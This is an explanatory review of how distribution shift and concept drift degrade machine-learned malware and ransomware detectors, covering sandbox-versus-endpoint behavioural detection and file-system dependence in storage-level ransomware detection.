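# Distribution shift and concept drift in machine-learned malware and ransomware detectors

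## What do learned malware detectors observe, and what does it mean for their data to shift?

Malware is software written to damage computers, take control of them or steal from their users. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Attackers often copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A malware detector classifies software as malicious or harmless. Older detectors relied mostly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Attackers evade signatures by rewriting, packing or encrypting their code. Vendors and researchers now widely use machine learning to catch malware that signatures miss.

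The developers of a learned detector collect programs, or recordings of what programs do, label each one malicious or harmless, and turn each into a list of numbers called features. A learning algorithm fits a function that turns the features into a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a score raises an alert. They usually take the labels from other sources. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, built a public collection of 3.2 million files and labelled them with the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They discarded the rest, so the collection lacks files that only a few products flag.

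### Four kinds of input

The input that takes the least work to collect is the file itself, which a detector can examine without running it. Joyce and colleagues describe each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, which summarize features such as its size, the entropy of its bytes (how random they look), the text strings inside it and fields from its headers. Some of the numbers come from the Rich header, an undocumented block of metadata that the developer's tools write about the program's compilation and linking. Rebuilding the same source code with a newer compiler can change this header without changing what the program does. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) lists such changes of compiler and library among the ways malware families evolve, along with new functions and deliberate disguise.

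File features are less useful when an attacker has packed or encrypted the code, so many products also monitor programs as they run. The record of one run is called a trace. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses traces that list a program's actions on files, registry keys (entries in Windows' settings database), other processes and mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate). Such traces come either from a sandbox, a controlled machine for running suspicious programs, or from endpoints, which are users' computers. Many malware developers build in a check for sandboxes, so a program can stop before it does anything harmful in a sandbox, leaving a short trace, but keep running on a user's computer. Trace length, which a detector can use as a feature, therefore depends on the machine as well as the program. So does much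 of the trace's content, and two traces of the same malicious program from different computers often have little in common.

A third group of detectors runs inside or next to the storage device, where an attacker who controls the operating system has more trouble switching them off. *On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (Reategui, Pletka and Diamantopoulos, 2024) describes one for ransomware. Its input is a stream of reads and writes, without file or program names. For each operation it records the time, the direction, the amount of data, the block address (the numbered location on the disk) and, for writes, the entropy of the data. It then summarizes each window of several seconds as 79 features. Ransomware can be recognized in this stream because it reads ordinary files and writes back encrypted ones, often to the addresses it has just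 read. Those addresses depend on the file system, the part of the operating system that determines where each piece of a file is stored. On freshly created volumes, Reategui and colleagues found many fragmented files under Windows' NTFS, considerably fewer under Linux's EXT4, and none under XFS, another Linux file system, so the same attack on the same documents would produce a different sequence of addresses on each.

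Finally, network detectors look for malware communicating with its operators. Most of this traffic now runs over TLS, the encryption protocol used by secure web pages, so the detector can use only packet sizes, timing and the few messages the two sides exchange before encryption begins. In the first message, the client lists the encryption methods it can use, called cipher suites. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) explains that choices of this kind reflect the application or the software library it uses. Malware authors commonly use the library that comes with the operating system. In the data behind *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020), over 90% of malicious connections used the Windows TLS library.

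*Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)* (Anderson, Paul and McGrew, 2016) compared malicious traffic from a Windows XP sandbox with harmless traffic from an office network where most machines ran Windows 7. About 40% of the malicious connections offered a cipher-suite list from Windows XP's default library, against about 0.4% of the office connections. A classifier trained on these data could therefore score well by recognising Windows XP. Anderson and colleagues saw the problem and repeated one of their tests without the connections that offered the Windows XP list.

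### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write x for the features of a sample and y for its label, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and label, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each combination of features occurs, regardless of label, and P(y) is the share of samples that are malicious. P(y | x) is the probability that a sample with given features is malicious, and P(x | y) is how often each combination of features occurs among malicious samples or among harmless ones. Standard learning methods assume that the training data and the data the detector sees in use come from the same joint distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between those two distributions. The usual names for its types follow *A unifying view on dataset shift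 in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a library update can make both malicious and harmless programs call a new system function. The correct label for any given set of features is unchanged, but the detector now receives combinations of features that were rare or absent in its training data.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an attack campaign might raise the share of malicious files from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 without changing the distribution of features within the malicious or benign class. If y is the malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or authorship), a change in the mix of families is also label shift.

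Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(y | x): the same features now go with a different label. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, give the example of a new malware family that looks just like harmless software in the features the detector uses. If 1 in 100 files with some set of features was malicious last year and 60 in 100 are malicious this year, the right verdict on those files has changed from harmless to malicious, and no threshold can separate the new malware from the harmless files that share its features. If P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, unlabelled data cannot reveal the change, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out.

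The types of shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) equals P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), so a change in the share of malware also changes the probability that a given file is malicious, even if malicious and harmless programs each look the same as before. A change in harmless traffic can have the same effect, as the Windows XP case illustrates. In those data, the XP cipher list was about 100 times as common among malicious connections as among harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, a connection that offered the list would be malicious with a probability of about 99%. On an office network whose own machines still ran XP, the list would be nearly worthless as evidence, so P(y | x) for that feature would be different even with the same malware.

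Researchers disagree about whether malware shows strict concept drift. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) argues that new families, trends among attackers and library updates affect only the distribution of the inputs, which makes malware drift a case of covariate shift. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) attribute covariate shift mainly to updates of harmless software, and hold that the evolution of malware changes the relation between features and labels. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the features. A program does not become malicious because a year has passed, so if x captured everything about a program, P(y | x) would hardly change. Real detectors use summaries, and two different programs can have the same summary. The covariate-only position therefore fits a complete description of software better than it fits the features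 detectors use.

Few malware papers use "concept drift" in its strict sense. Barbero and colleagues, and Alam and colleagues after them, apply the term to all three types because one can rarely work out how much of the error each type causes. *CITADEL* (2025), a paper on Android malware, and the general survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) both formally define it as any change over time in P(x, y). Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) define the types differently in *FARM*, using "label drift" for the appearance of new families and "covariate drift" for change within known ones. Readers can therefore infer little from "concept drift" in a paper's title beyond the claim that the data change over time.

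### Change between machines and change over time

These definitions don't specify what causes a shift, but two causes matter for malware detectors. Environment shift comes from a different machine, operating system, file system, workload or network at the same point in time. Data also shifts over time, as attackers write new malware and everyone else updates their software. Malware researchers usually mean this second kind of shift when they write "concept drift".

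Kaya and colleagues point out that drift over time builds up, with earlier work reporting a performance drop of more than 50% over two years, whereas the shift from sandbox to endpoint is present from the moment of deployment. The two also need different fixes, because a vendor who retrains every month on new malware from the same sandbox keeps the data current but doesn't remove the difference between sandbox and endpoint.

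Experiments need care to separate the causes of shift. Kaya and colleagues wanted to compare sandboxes with endpoints, and their endpoint traces dated from 2018, so they searched for sandbox traces from about the same period instead of running the old programs again. Malware often stops working once its operators' servers disappear, so fresh runs would have mixed the effect of the machine with the effect of the date. Anderson and colleagues gathered malicious traffic over ten months and office traffic over eight days near the end of that period and just after it, so both the machines and the dates differed between the two classes. Some changes also involve both kinds of shift. For example, a new compiler version changes the software around the malware, but it spreads over months, so it will look like drift in a dataset sorted by date.

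### Error rates, and why rarity matters

To say how much a shift costs, one needs measures of error. Call an alert on a malicious sample a true positive (TP) and an alert on a harmless one a false positive (FP). A malicious sample without an alert is a false negative (FN), and a harmless one without an alert is a true negative (TN). Then:

- True-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious samples that the detector catches.
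- False-negative rate (FNR) = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − TPR, the share it misses.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless samples that set off an alert.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR), the harmonic mean of precision and TPR.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when malware is rare. If 1 file in 100 is malicious, a detector that never raises an alert is 99% accurate.

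Raising the threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Kaya and colleagues, like others before them, report the TPR at a fixed FPR of 1%. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) mention in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that missed malware can cause data loss and system downtime, and that too many false alarms can lead users to ignore a real one.

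Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 95 of them and also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless files, so its precision is 95 / 194, or 49%. If the TPR falls to 17%, the level that Kaya and colleagues measured for sandbox-trained detectors on endpoints, the detector catches only 17 malicious files but still raises 99 false alerts, and precision drops to about 15%. The table repeats this calculation for other shares of malware, with the FPR fixed at 1%. Fractional counts are averages over many such batches.

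| Malicious files in 10,000 | TPR | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 17% | 850 | 50 | 94% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 17% | 17 | 99 | 15% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.7 | 99.9 | 2% | 0.03 |

With 10 malicious files instead of 100, the intact detector's precision falls from 49% to 9%. The detector has not changed, so the fall is due entirely to label shift. Its F1 score is now 0.16, the same as that of the detector that misses 83% of a larger batch of malware. F1 alone therefore does not distinguish a detector that has failed from one that works as before when malware is rarer. TPR and FPR do, because each is a rate within one class and is unaffected by a change in the share of malware. This matters for drift studies that report monthly F1, or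 its average over time (the area under time, AUT), whenever the share of malware varies between months.

The top rows of the table show the opposite problem. Joyce and colleagues put equal numbers of malicious and harmless files into each week of EMBER2024, which is convenient for training. In a test set with that balance, a detector could lose most of its TPR and still have a precision of 94%.

Stefan Axelsson made the underlying argument about intrusion detection in 2000, in his work on the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) note in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that malware is usually much rarer in practice than in experiments. Its frequency depends on the setting, but *Machine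 Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes 1 malicious example in 10,000 as common in security data. At that frequency, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for half of its alerts to be correct.

The share of malware also depends on what one counts. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) examined 17,577 encrypted connections from real intrusions, of which 55.1% went to the attackers' servers. Many were repeat connections between the same two machines. Grouping those together left 2,132 groups, of which 4.2% were malicious. That share is closer to what a security team faces when it decides which servers to block. A rule that flags everything has an F1 of 0.711 when counting connections, but would have an F1 of about 0.08 when counting groups.

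## Why does a detector trained in a sandbox miss malware on users' computers?

Researchers usually train a behavioural detector on traces from one sandbox and test it on more traces from the same sandbox. On that test, recent designs catch about 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. But vendors need detectors that work on customers' computers, which have different software and settings and a person using them. Kaya and colleagues tested detectors on traces from such computers. Detectors trained in a sandbox caught about 17% of the malware, and those trained on traces from users' computers caught about 49%. Part of the loss comes from the change in environment, called environment shift, and part comes from the test programs being harder to classify.

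### Which programs reach a behavioural detector

An endpoint protection product applies a series of filters, starting with the fastest. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for Windows, as far as vendors disclose it. The product first compares a file with signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless programs, which takes hundredths of a second. A model then scores the file's static features in a fraction of a second. If that score is inconclusive, the product analyses the program's behaviour, which often takes several seconds.

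Ponte and colleagues built an open-source system of this kind with an adjustable threshold, δ. The system treats a file as harmless if the static model's estimated malware probability p is at most δ, and as malicious if p is at least 1 − δ. It sends all other files to the behavioural model. With δ = 0.01, the static model settles only files that it scores at most 1% or at least 99%. The signatures and the list of harmless programs alone settled 21% of the 100,212 training files.

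Products differ in where they analyse behaviour. In the design that *FDM* (2026) describes, a model on the user's computer scores behaviour right after the signature check and uploads suspicious samples to the vendor's cloud. Kaya and colleagues consider a detector that must classify each program as it runs on the user's computer. Running each unknown program in a sandbox first would cause unacceptable delays, so the detector has only the trace from that computer, and if the program is malware, it has already begun to infect the machine.

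A detector that runs after other filters receives only the programs those filters could not classify, but researchers mostly take their samples from public collections, which also contain the easy cases.

### The endpoint experiment

The endpoint data came from an anti-malware vendor, which recorded programs whose status was unsettled on its customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had already used these recordings to study how programs behave on different machines. Kaya and colleagues reprocessed and relabelled the recordings to get about 1 million traces of 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. For sandbox training, they collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes, one run by Tencent and one by VirusTotal. They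 kept only sandbox traces dated within six months of the program's first appearance.

The three sources recorded different details, so the team kept only the actions that all three log: creating files, processes and mutexes, creating and deleting registry keys, and injecting code into other processes. To measure the effect of this reduction, they also trained a model on the fuller traces from the Tencent sandbox. The extra detail raised the share of malware caught in that sandbox from 95.0% to 97.8%, but lowered it in the other sandbox from 60.7% to 53.4%.

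The team trained three types of model from earlier research on programs first seen before 1 April 2018 and tested them on later ones. They counted a test program as malicious if more than five of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The simplest model counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, such as a folder and the file inside it, and passes the counts to a neural network. The other two process the trace as text, one with convolution and attention and the other with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

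One program can have many endpoint traces, and a few malicious programs had more than 400. For each test, the team therefore drew one trace per program at random from the 24 hours after the program first appeared. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the TPRs.

The pair-counting model did best on endpoints. The table shows its TPR, averaged over the 20 versions that scored highest on the endpoint test set. The sandbox results in the bottom row come from Kaya and colleagues' project website.

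| Training traces | Tested on Tencent sandbox | Tested on VirusTotal sandbox | Tested on endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | 93.2% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | 34.5% | 79.3% | 17.3% |
| Endpoints | 9.0% | 20.9% | 49.5% |

A developer without endpoint data would have to choose among versions of the model by their sandbox scores. The version that scored highest in the Tencent sandbox, where the model was trained, scored 95.0% there but only 11.2% on endpoints.

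The model trained on endpoint traces (bottom row) did even worse in the Tencent sandbox than the sandbox-trained models did on endpoints, so endpoint traces are not simply a harder version of sandbox traces. But the endpoint-trained model also missed half of the malware when tested on endpoints, so a change of environment can't be the only reason detectors miss malware.

### Harder programs and doubtful labels

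To estimate the effect of the earlier filters, Kaya and colleagues kept the Tencent sandbox for both training and testing but resampled the test set so that each malware family had the same share as in the endpoint samples. This change alone lowered the TPR from 93.2% to 63.2%. It is an example of label shift, as described in the previous section, with the malware family as the label.

Much of the difference lies in generic malware, which antivirus products flag without assigning it to a known family. It made up 23.8% of the malicious endpoint samples and 4.8% of those in the sandbox test set. The sandbox-trained model caught 38.4% of generic malware even in the sandbox that supplied its training data.

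The 63.2% figure is only a rough estimate of the filters' effect. The Chindo and InstallCore families together made up 13.5% of the endpoint malware but were almost absent from the sandbox test set, so resampling can hardly represent them. Resampling also leaves the harmless programs unchanged, and within each family it uses samples from public collections, some of which the vendor's static filters might have caught. Still, the drop from 63.2% to 16.7% is larger than the drop from 93.2% to 63.2%, so the mix of malware families seems to explain well under half of the loss for a sandbox-trained detector.

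Harmless programs that reach the last filter are also hard to classify. Microsoft was the most common publisher of harmless programs in the endpoint test set, and almost all of its samples were updates for Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the endpoint-trained model gave them an average malware score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for harmless traces. The sandbox test set contained only two of these updates.

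Borderline samples, which 1 to 19 engines flagged, also made up more of the endpoint test set (27.7%) than of the sandbox test set (15.9%). Many earlier studies discarded such samples. When Kaya and colleagues did the same, the endpoint-trained model's TPR rose from 49.5% to 66.9% and the sandbox-trained model's from 16.7% to 22.6%. A detector in use has to classify borderline samples too, so studies that leave them out report better results than a customer would get.

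Some of the borderline labels are probably wrong. Of 19 training samples from the game platform Roblox, six were labeled malware because more than five antivirus engines had flagged them. None of the 29 Roblox samples in the test set were labeled malware, but the trained model gave them an average score of 40%, high enough to risk false alarms.

The team also compared its training labels with more recent ones, found that they agreed for 97% of the endpoint samples, and concluded that label noise had little effect. But it had found labels from before April 2018 for only about 24% of those samples, so the comparison may understate how often labels change. The comparison also can't reveal errors that the engines never corrected.

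### What a sandbox adds to a trace

Traces from one sandbox resemble each other far more than traces from users' computers do. Kaya and colleagues measured this with the normalized compression distance, which is close to 0 if two traces compressed together take hardly more space than one, and close to 1 if they share almost nothing. For samples of the ransomware WannaCry, the average distance between two traces was 0.16 within the Tencent sandbox and 0.44 between users' computers. For programs from the browser maker Opera, it was 0.05 and 0.69. Tens of thousands of sandbox traces therefore cover less variety than one would expect from their number.

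The distance between sandbox and endpoint traces was mostly larger still, at 0.67 for WannaCry. The sandbox-trained model's scores also fell as this distance grew. For the malware family Emotet, the model's average score was 90% for endpoint traces at a distance of 0.60 from the family's sandbox traces, and about 60% for those at a distance of 0.75.

Some of the difference comes from the programs installed on the sandbox machine. The music program Spotify appeared in the traces of 3.0% of the training samples from the VirusTotal sandbox, all of them malicious. This is probably because Spotify was preinstalled there and some malware attaches itself to whatever programs it finds. Similarly, the Chinese browser Sogou Explorer appeared in the traces of 9.0% of samples from the Tencent sandbox, again all malicious. On endpoints, each program appeared for 0.2% of samples, none of them malicious.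 The team found more than 100 such artefacts. A learning algorithm that minimizes errors on sandbox data will use them, because in the sandbox they are nearly perfect evidence of malware.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such false clues by having a large language model write the detection rules. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 rules for suspicious behaviour from sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs. The team kept 8,648 of them, mainly by discarding faulty rules and any that matched at least one of 7,006 harmless programs. They suggest that a conventional classifier would treat Spotify as a sign of malware, whereas a language model won't because it can identify Spotify as a music service. On later samples, the rules had a TPR of 94.2% at an FPR of 1.6%. Since the training and test reports came from the same seven sandboxes, it is unknown whether the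 rules also work on users' computers.

A detector can also learn a misleading pattern from malware that stops early in a sandbox. In the Tencent sandbox, very short traces were much more likely to be malicious than longer ones, and the model trained there gave the shortest traces the highest scores. On endpoints, short traces were no more likely to be malicious than others. Traces with fewer than ten actions made up about 20% of the endpoint data, and an improved version of the model had a TPR of 15% on them, compared with 20% on all endpoint traces.

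Kaya and colleagues also compared 9 malware families whose traces were shorter in the sandbox than on endpoints with 21 families whose traces were longer in the sandbox. In sandbox tests, the model detected 89.8% of samples from the 9 families and 83.0% from the 21, so malware that was less active in the sandbox than on endpoints was easier for this model to detect there. On endpoints, the model detected 20.4% of samples from the 9 families and 23.3% from the 21. This reversal is weak evidence because the 9 families had only 49 endpoint samples, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to one or two programs.

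The rules in *Trident* have the opposite weakness. They match particular malicious actions, so a nearly empty report contains nothing that triggers them. In all seven sandboxes, the malware that Saul and colleagues missed had much shorter reports than the malware they caught.

### One program on many computers

Avllazagaj and colleagues measured how much a program's behaviour varies between users, using 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million computers. Their data covered 2,424 malicious and 22,443 harmless programs, each recorded on at least ten machines, as well as 1,621 unwanted programs such as adware. For each program, they counted the actions in every trace and calculated the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the counts (the interquartile range). The median gap was 59 actions for malicious programs and 8 for harmless ones. For file creation alone, it was about 34 for malicious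 programs and about 2 for harmless ones.

The worm Ramnit, for example, carries out an extra step that creates dozens of mutexes, but only when it runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. A detector trained on traces from a Windows 7 sandbox could learn to identify the worm by these mutexes and then miss it on most other computers.

Malware's behavior varied less over time than between machines. When malware ran again on the same computer a week later, its trace lacked about six of the earlier actions on average and contained about one new action. Some actions probably disappeared because the malware had already created the files. The names of files and registry keys were less stable than the number of actions, and at least half of the malicious programs reused none of the names. Avllazagaj and colleagues still conclude that an analyst learns more from runs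 on different machines than from runs on different days.

They also estimated how many computers an analyst needs traces from. File names from a single trace of a malicious program were enough to recognize, on average, 82% of its runs on other computers. Traces from three computers raised this to about 90%, and further ones added little. For file paths, the gains continued up to about seven computers. Kaya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of endpoint traces per program in their training data. The TPR was 43.0% with 1 trace, 44.8% with 2, 49.5% with 4 and 49.9% with 16. Both results rest on data from the same vendor, so they don't independently confirm each other.

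This variety makes a detector's verdict depend on which user runs the program. The endpoint-trained model's scores for the same program varied across computers, with an average standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points for malicious programs and 5.6 for harmless ones. Harmless programs vary partly because people use them differently. The Roblox launcher, for example, either downloads a long list of game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it only downloaded files, and in the other it wrote a log file and stopped. Training data from either sandbox therefore contains no trace of the launcher starting a game.

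Kaya and colleagues found at least one of WannaCry's well-known signs of infection in 97.7% of its endpoint traces, so its malicious activity was nearly always there to detect. For this family, at least, low detection on endpoints is therefore unlikely to be simply because the malware did nothing harmful in many of the recorded runs.

### Attempts to close the gap

Adding a second sandbox to the training data barely helped. The best model trained on traces from both caught 17.5% of endpoint malware, against 17.3% with the VirusTotal sandbox alone. The second sandbox was more useful for choosing between trained models. When the team ranked versions of the pair-counting model trained in the Tencent sandbox by their results there, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.03 with the ranking on endpoints. Ranking them by their results in the other sandbox raised the correlation to 0.45. Choosing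 models this way raised the endpoint TPR from 11.2% to 13.9%.

Kaya and colleagues next tried ReAct, one of several rejection methods, which withhold a verdict on samples that look too unlike the training data. ReAct caps unusually large values in a neural network's last hidden layer, which makes the network's confidence a better guide to whether an input resembles its training data. The team set it to reject 15% of the test traces from the Tencent sandbox, where the model had been trained. On endpoints, the same setting rejected 67.7% of malicious and 46.4% of harmless traces, and the TPR on the remaining traces was 25.6%.

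With rejection, the model detected about a quarter of the malicious traces on which it gave a verdict, compared with 16.7% of all malicious traces without rejection. But it gave a verdict on only 32.3% of the malicious traces, so it caught about 8% of all the malware, half of what it caught without rejection. Rejection would help only if someone examined the rejected programs, which included nearly half of the harmless ones. Earlier work on drift over time had found that rejection affects malware much more than harmless software. Here it affected both, as one would expect if all the programs, harmless and malicious, had moved from the sandbox to users' computers.

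The remaining methods changed the training itself. To limit the harm from doubtful labels, the team replaced the labels 0 and 1 with soft labels, which can lie in between. If d engines flag a program, its soft label is

y = min((d / 20)^0.75, 1)

A program that six engines flag gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so training penalizes the model less for giving it a low malware score. A program that 20 or more engines flag still gets a 1. These soft labels raised the endpoint-trained pair-counting model from 49.5% to 50.6%. The model with convolution and attention gained more, from 43.5% to 49.2%, probably because a more complex model fits wrong labels more closely.

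Giving each malware family the same weight in the sandbox training data reduced the endpoint TPR from 16.7% to 15.9%. The data contained more than 600 families, some of them tiny or wrongly named. Matching the family mix of the endpoint training data instead raised the TPR to 20.0%. A vendor could estimate that mix from threat reports without collecting any endpoint traces.

The last method was invariant learning, which rewards a model for treating different traces of one program alike. The network first turns each trace x into a list of numbers, enc(x), from which it then calculates the score. For every pair of traces x₀ and x₁ that come from the same program but from different machines, the training procedure compares the two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The quantity to minimize is

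L = L_class − α × (average of cos(enc(x₀), enc(x₁)) over all pairs)

L_class is the usual penalty for wrong verdicts, and α sets the weight given to similarity. If α is too large, the network can minimize the second term by giving every program the same list, which makes malicious and harmless programs indistinguishable. Domain-adversarial training has a related aim but uses a second network trained to identify the source of each sample.

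With about 15,000 pairs containing one trace from each sandbox, the sandbox-trained model's endpoint TPR rose from 20.0% to 21.6%, the best result without endpoint traces in training. For the endpoint-trained model, pairs from different users' computers raised the endpoint TPR from 50.6% to 51.8%. The training removed some of the differences between the sandboxes, but much of the sandbox's influence remained. A simple classifier could identify a trace's sandbox from enc(x) in 94% of cases before the training and in 74% afterwards, which is still well above chance.

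According to the project website, the model that reached 21.6% on endpoints caught 69.0% of malware in the Tencent sandbox, compared with 93.2% for the standard model. A researcher who tested only in that sandbox would have rejected the model that works better on users' computers.

Collecting endpoint traces helped much more than any of these methods. With two traces per program, the TPR was 35% using a quarter of the endpoint training set, 41% using half and 46% using all of it. With less than about 30% of the endpoint data, the best approach was to train on sandbox traces first and then adjust only the final layer on endpoint traces, which gained 3 to 5 points over training from scratch. With more endpoint data, training from scratch was best. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would raise the TPR to sandbox levels. If every doubling kept adding five points, reaching 95% would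 take about ten doublings, from about 500 malicious training programs to half a million.

### How firm the numbers are

The endpoint test set contained only about 400 malicious programs. Sampling error alone therefore gives a 95% margin of roughly 4 points in either direction for a TPR near 17%, and about 5 points for one near 50%. The drop from 95% to 17% is far larger than that. Soft labels and invariant learning together raised the endpoint-trained model's TPR from 49.5% to 51.8%, which is about nine more programs detected. Comparing two models on the same programs is more precise than these margins suggest, but a gain of one or two points might still not hold on another set of malware.

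Kaya and colleagues also chose their models by their results on the test data, because they had too few malicious endpoint samples for a separate validation set. This makes the endpoint figures somewhat too high, although averaging over 20 models limits the effect. They set the alert threshold on the test data as well, so that exactly 1% of harmless endpoint programs raised an alert. A vendor with only sandbox traces would have to set the threshold on those traces and might get a quite different false-positive rate on customers' computers.

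The data come from one vendor's customers in 2018 and cover only Windows programs, without their network activity. The models also used complete traces, which exist only after a program has finished. A detector that must stop ransomware before it encrypts files would have only part of the trace and would probably catch fewer samples. Nobody outside the two companies knew how the sandboxes were configured, so the study can't show how much a more realistic sandbox would help.

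A security product can catch most malware even if its last filter has a TPR of 17%. If the earlier filters stop 95% of all malware, a behavioural detector that catches 17% of the rest raises the total to about 95.9%, and one that catches 49% raises it to about 97.5%. Kaya and colleagues could not measure the whole chain because they had the program files for less than 10% of their endpoint samples. Ponte and colleagues have since tested a complete chain and found that passing only uncertain files to the next stage saves time with little loss of detection. However, their behavioural stage used traces from an emulator, so the test did not cover the shift from sandbox to endpoint.

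The endpoint study's team offers to test other researchers' detectors on its data. In January 2026, its public ranking still listed only the team's own six entries, all from March 2025.

*Whetstones* (2026) tested detectors trained on endpoints, using public recordings from a network of 500 Windows 10 computers that the US defence research agency DARPA set up for a security exercise. A detector trained on several computers together, with locally adjusted alert thresholds, raised no false alarms on other computers on the same day. A week later, it flagged between 5% and 24% of harmless events. On this network, time mattered more than the change of computer, the reverse of what Avllazagaj and colleagues found for malware. The two results are compatible because *Whetstones* measured false alarms on computers running the same version of Windows, while the earlier study compared malware's actions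 across millions of differently equipped machines.

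## Why does a ransomware detector trained on one file system fail on another?

A detector inside a storage device has to recognise ransomware from the pattern of reads and writes alone. That pattern comes partly from the ransomware and partly from the file system and whatever else is running on the computer. In December 2024, Reategui and colleagues at IBM Research and the Swiss university EPFL measured how much detectors depend on the part that doesn't come from the ransomware. A detector they trained on NTFS, a Windows file system, missed 60% of the ransomware activity on XFS, a Linux file system.

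### How an attack looks from the disk

When ransomware overwrites a file with its encrypted version, it writes to storage addresses that it has just read, a pattern called write-after-read. *Ransom Access Memories* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) recorded this pattern on virtual disks at the cloud provider Alibaba. When the ransomware BeijingCrypt attacked a virtual machine, write-after-read operations rose from 0 to 100% of writes to the system disk after about a minute. Their share stayed high for more than 20 minutes and dropped back to 0 when the attack ended.

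The pattern is less clear if the ransomware writes the encrypted copy to a new file and deletes the original, because the file system puts the copy in free space. Some file systems, such as Btrfs on Linux, normally write changed data to a new address even when a program overwrites a file in place. A detector that relied on write-after-read would find little evidence of an attack on such a file system.

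Entropy is an ambiguous sign of ransomware, because encrypted data look random but so do the photos, videos and zip archives that people save all the time. *Building efficient ML models for ransomware detection in storage systems* (Pletka, 2024), a presentation of IBM's work on its own storage products, reports that only about 4 of the 20 most useful features, out of 110 in total, were related to entropy. The Samsung detectors in *Learning the Language of NVMe Streams for Ransomware Detection* (Bringoltz, Halperin et al., 2025) don't use entropy, only the time, direction, size and address of each command. Most of the useful information is therefore in where, when and in what amounts data are read and written, all of which vary between computers.

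Reategui and colleagues trained their detectors with XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every branch of a tree compares one feature with a fixed number. Suppose ransomware reads a 1-megabyte document in four equal pieces. If the pieces lie at positions 100 to 103, their average distance from the mean position is 1. If the file is fragmented, with pieces at positions 100, 101, 5,000 and 9,000, the average distance is about 3,450. A tree trained on fragmented disks might learn to classify values above 500 as suspicious. On a disk with unbroken files, the same attack on the same document would produce a value of 1 and be treated as harmless at that branch.

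### From one file system to another

Reategui and colleagues produced training data with both real ransomware and WannaLaugh, a program that imitates ransomware's disk activity. An emulator can repeat the same attack on each file system, which makes it easier to separate the effects of a change in environment from those of a change in malware. But it can also leave out something that real attackers do, so the tests with real samples matter too.

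Reategui and colleagues first examined an earlier detection method. When trained on NTFS, it had an F1 score of 98% on NTFS, 74% on EXT4 and 70% on XFS. Testing only on NTFS would not have revealed the drop.

A detector using the researchers' own features still performed poorly on file systems it wasn't trained on. When trained on NTFS and tested on XFS, it had an F1 score of 52% and a false-negative rate of 60%. These figures imply a precision of roughly three quarters, so the detector raised few alerts and most of them were right. When trained on EXT4 and tested on NTFS, it missed only 4% of the ransomware activity but raised false alerts on 37% of the harmless activity.

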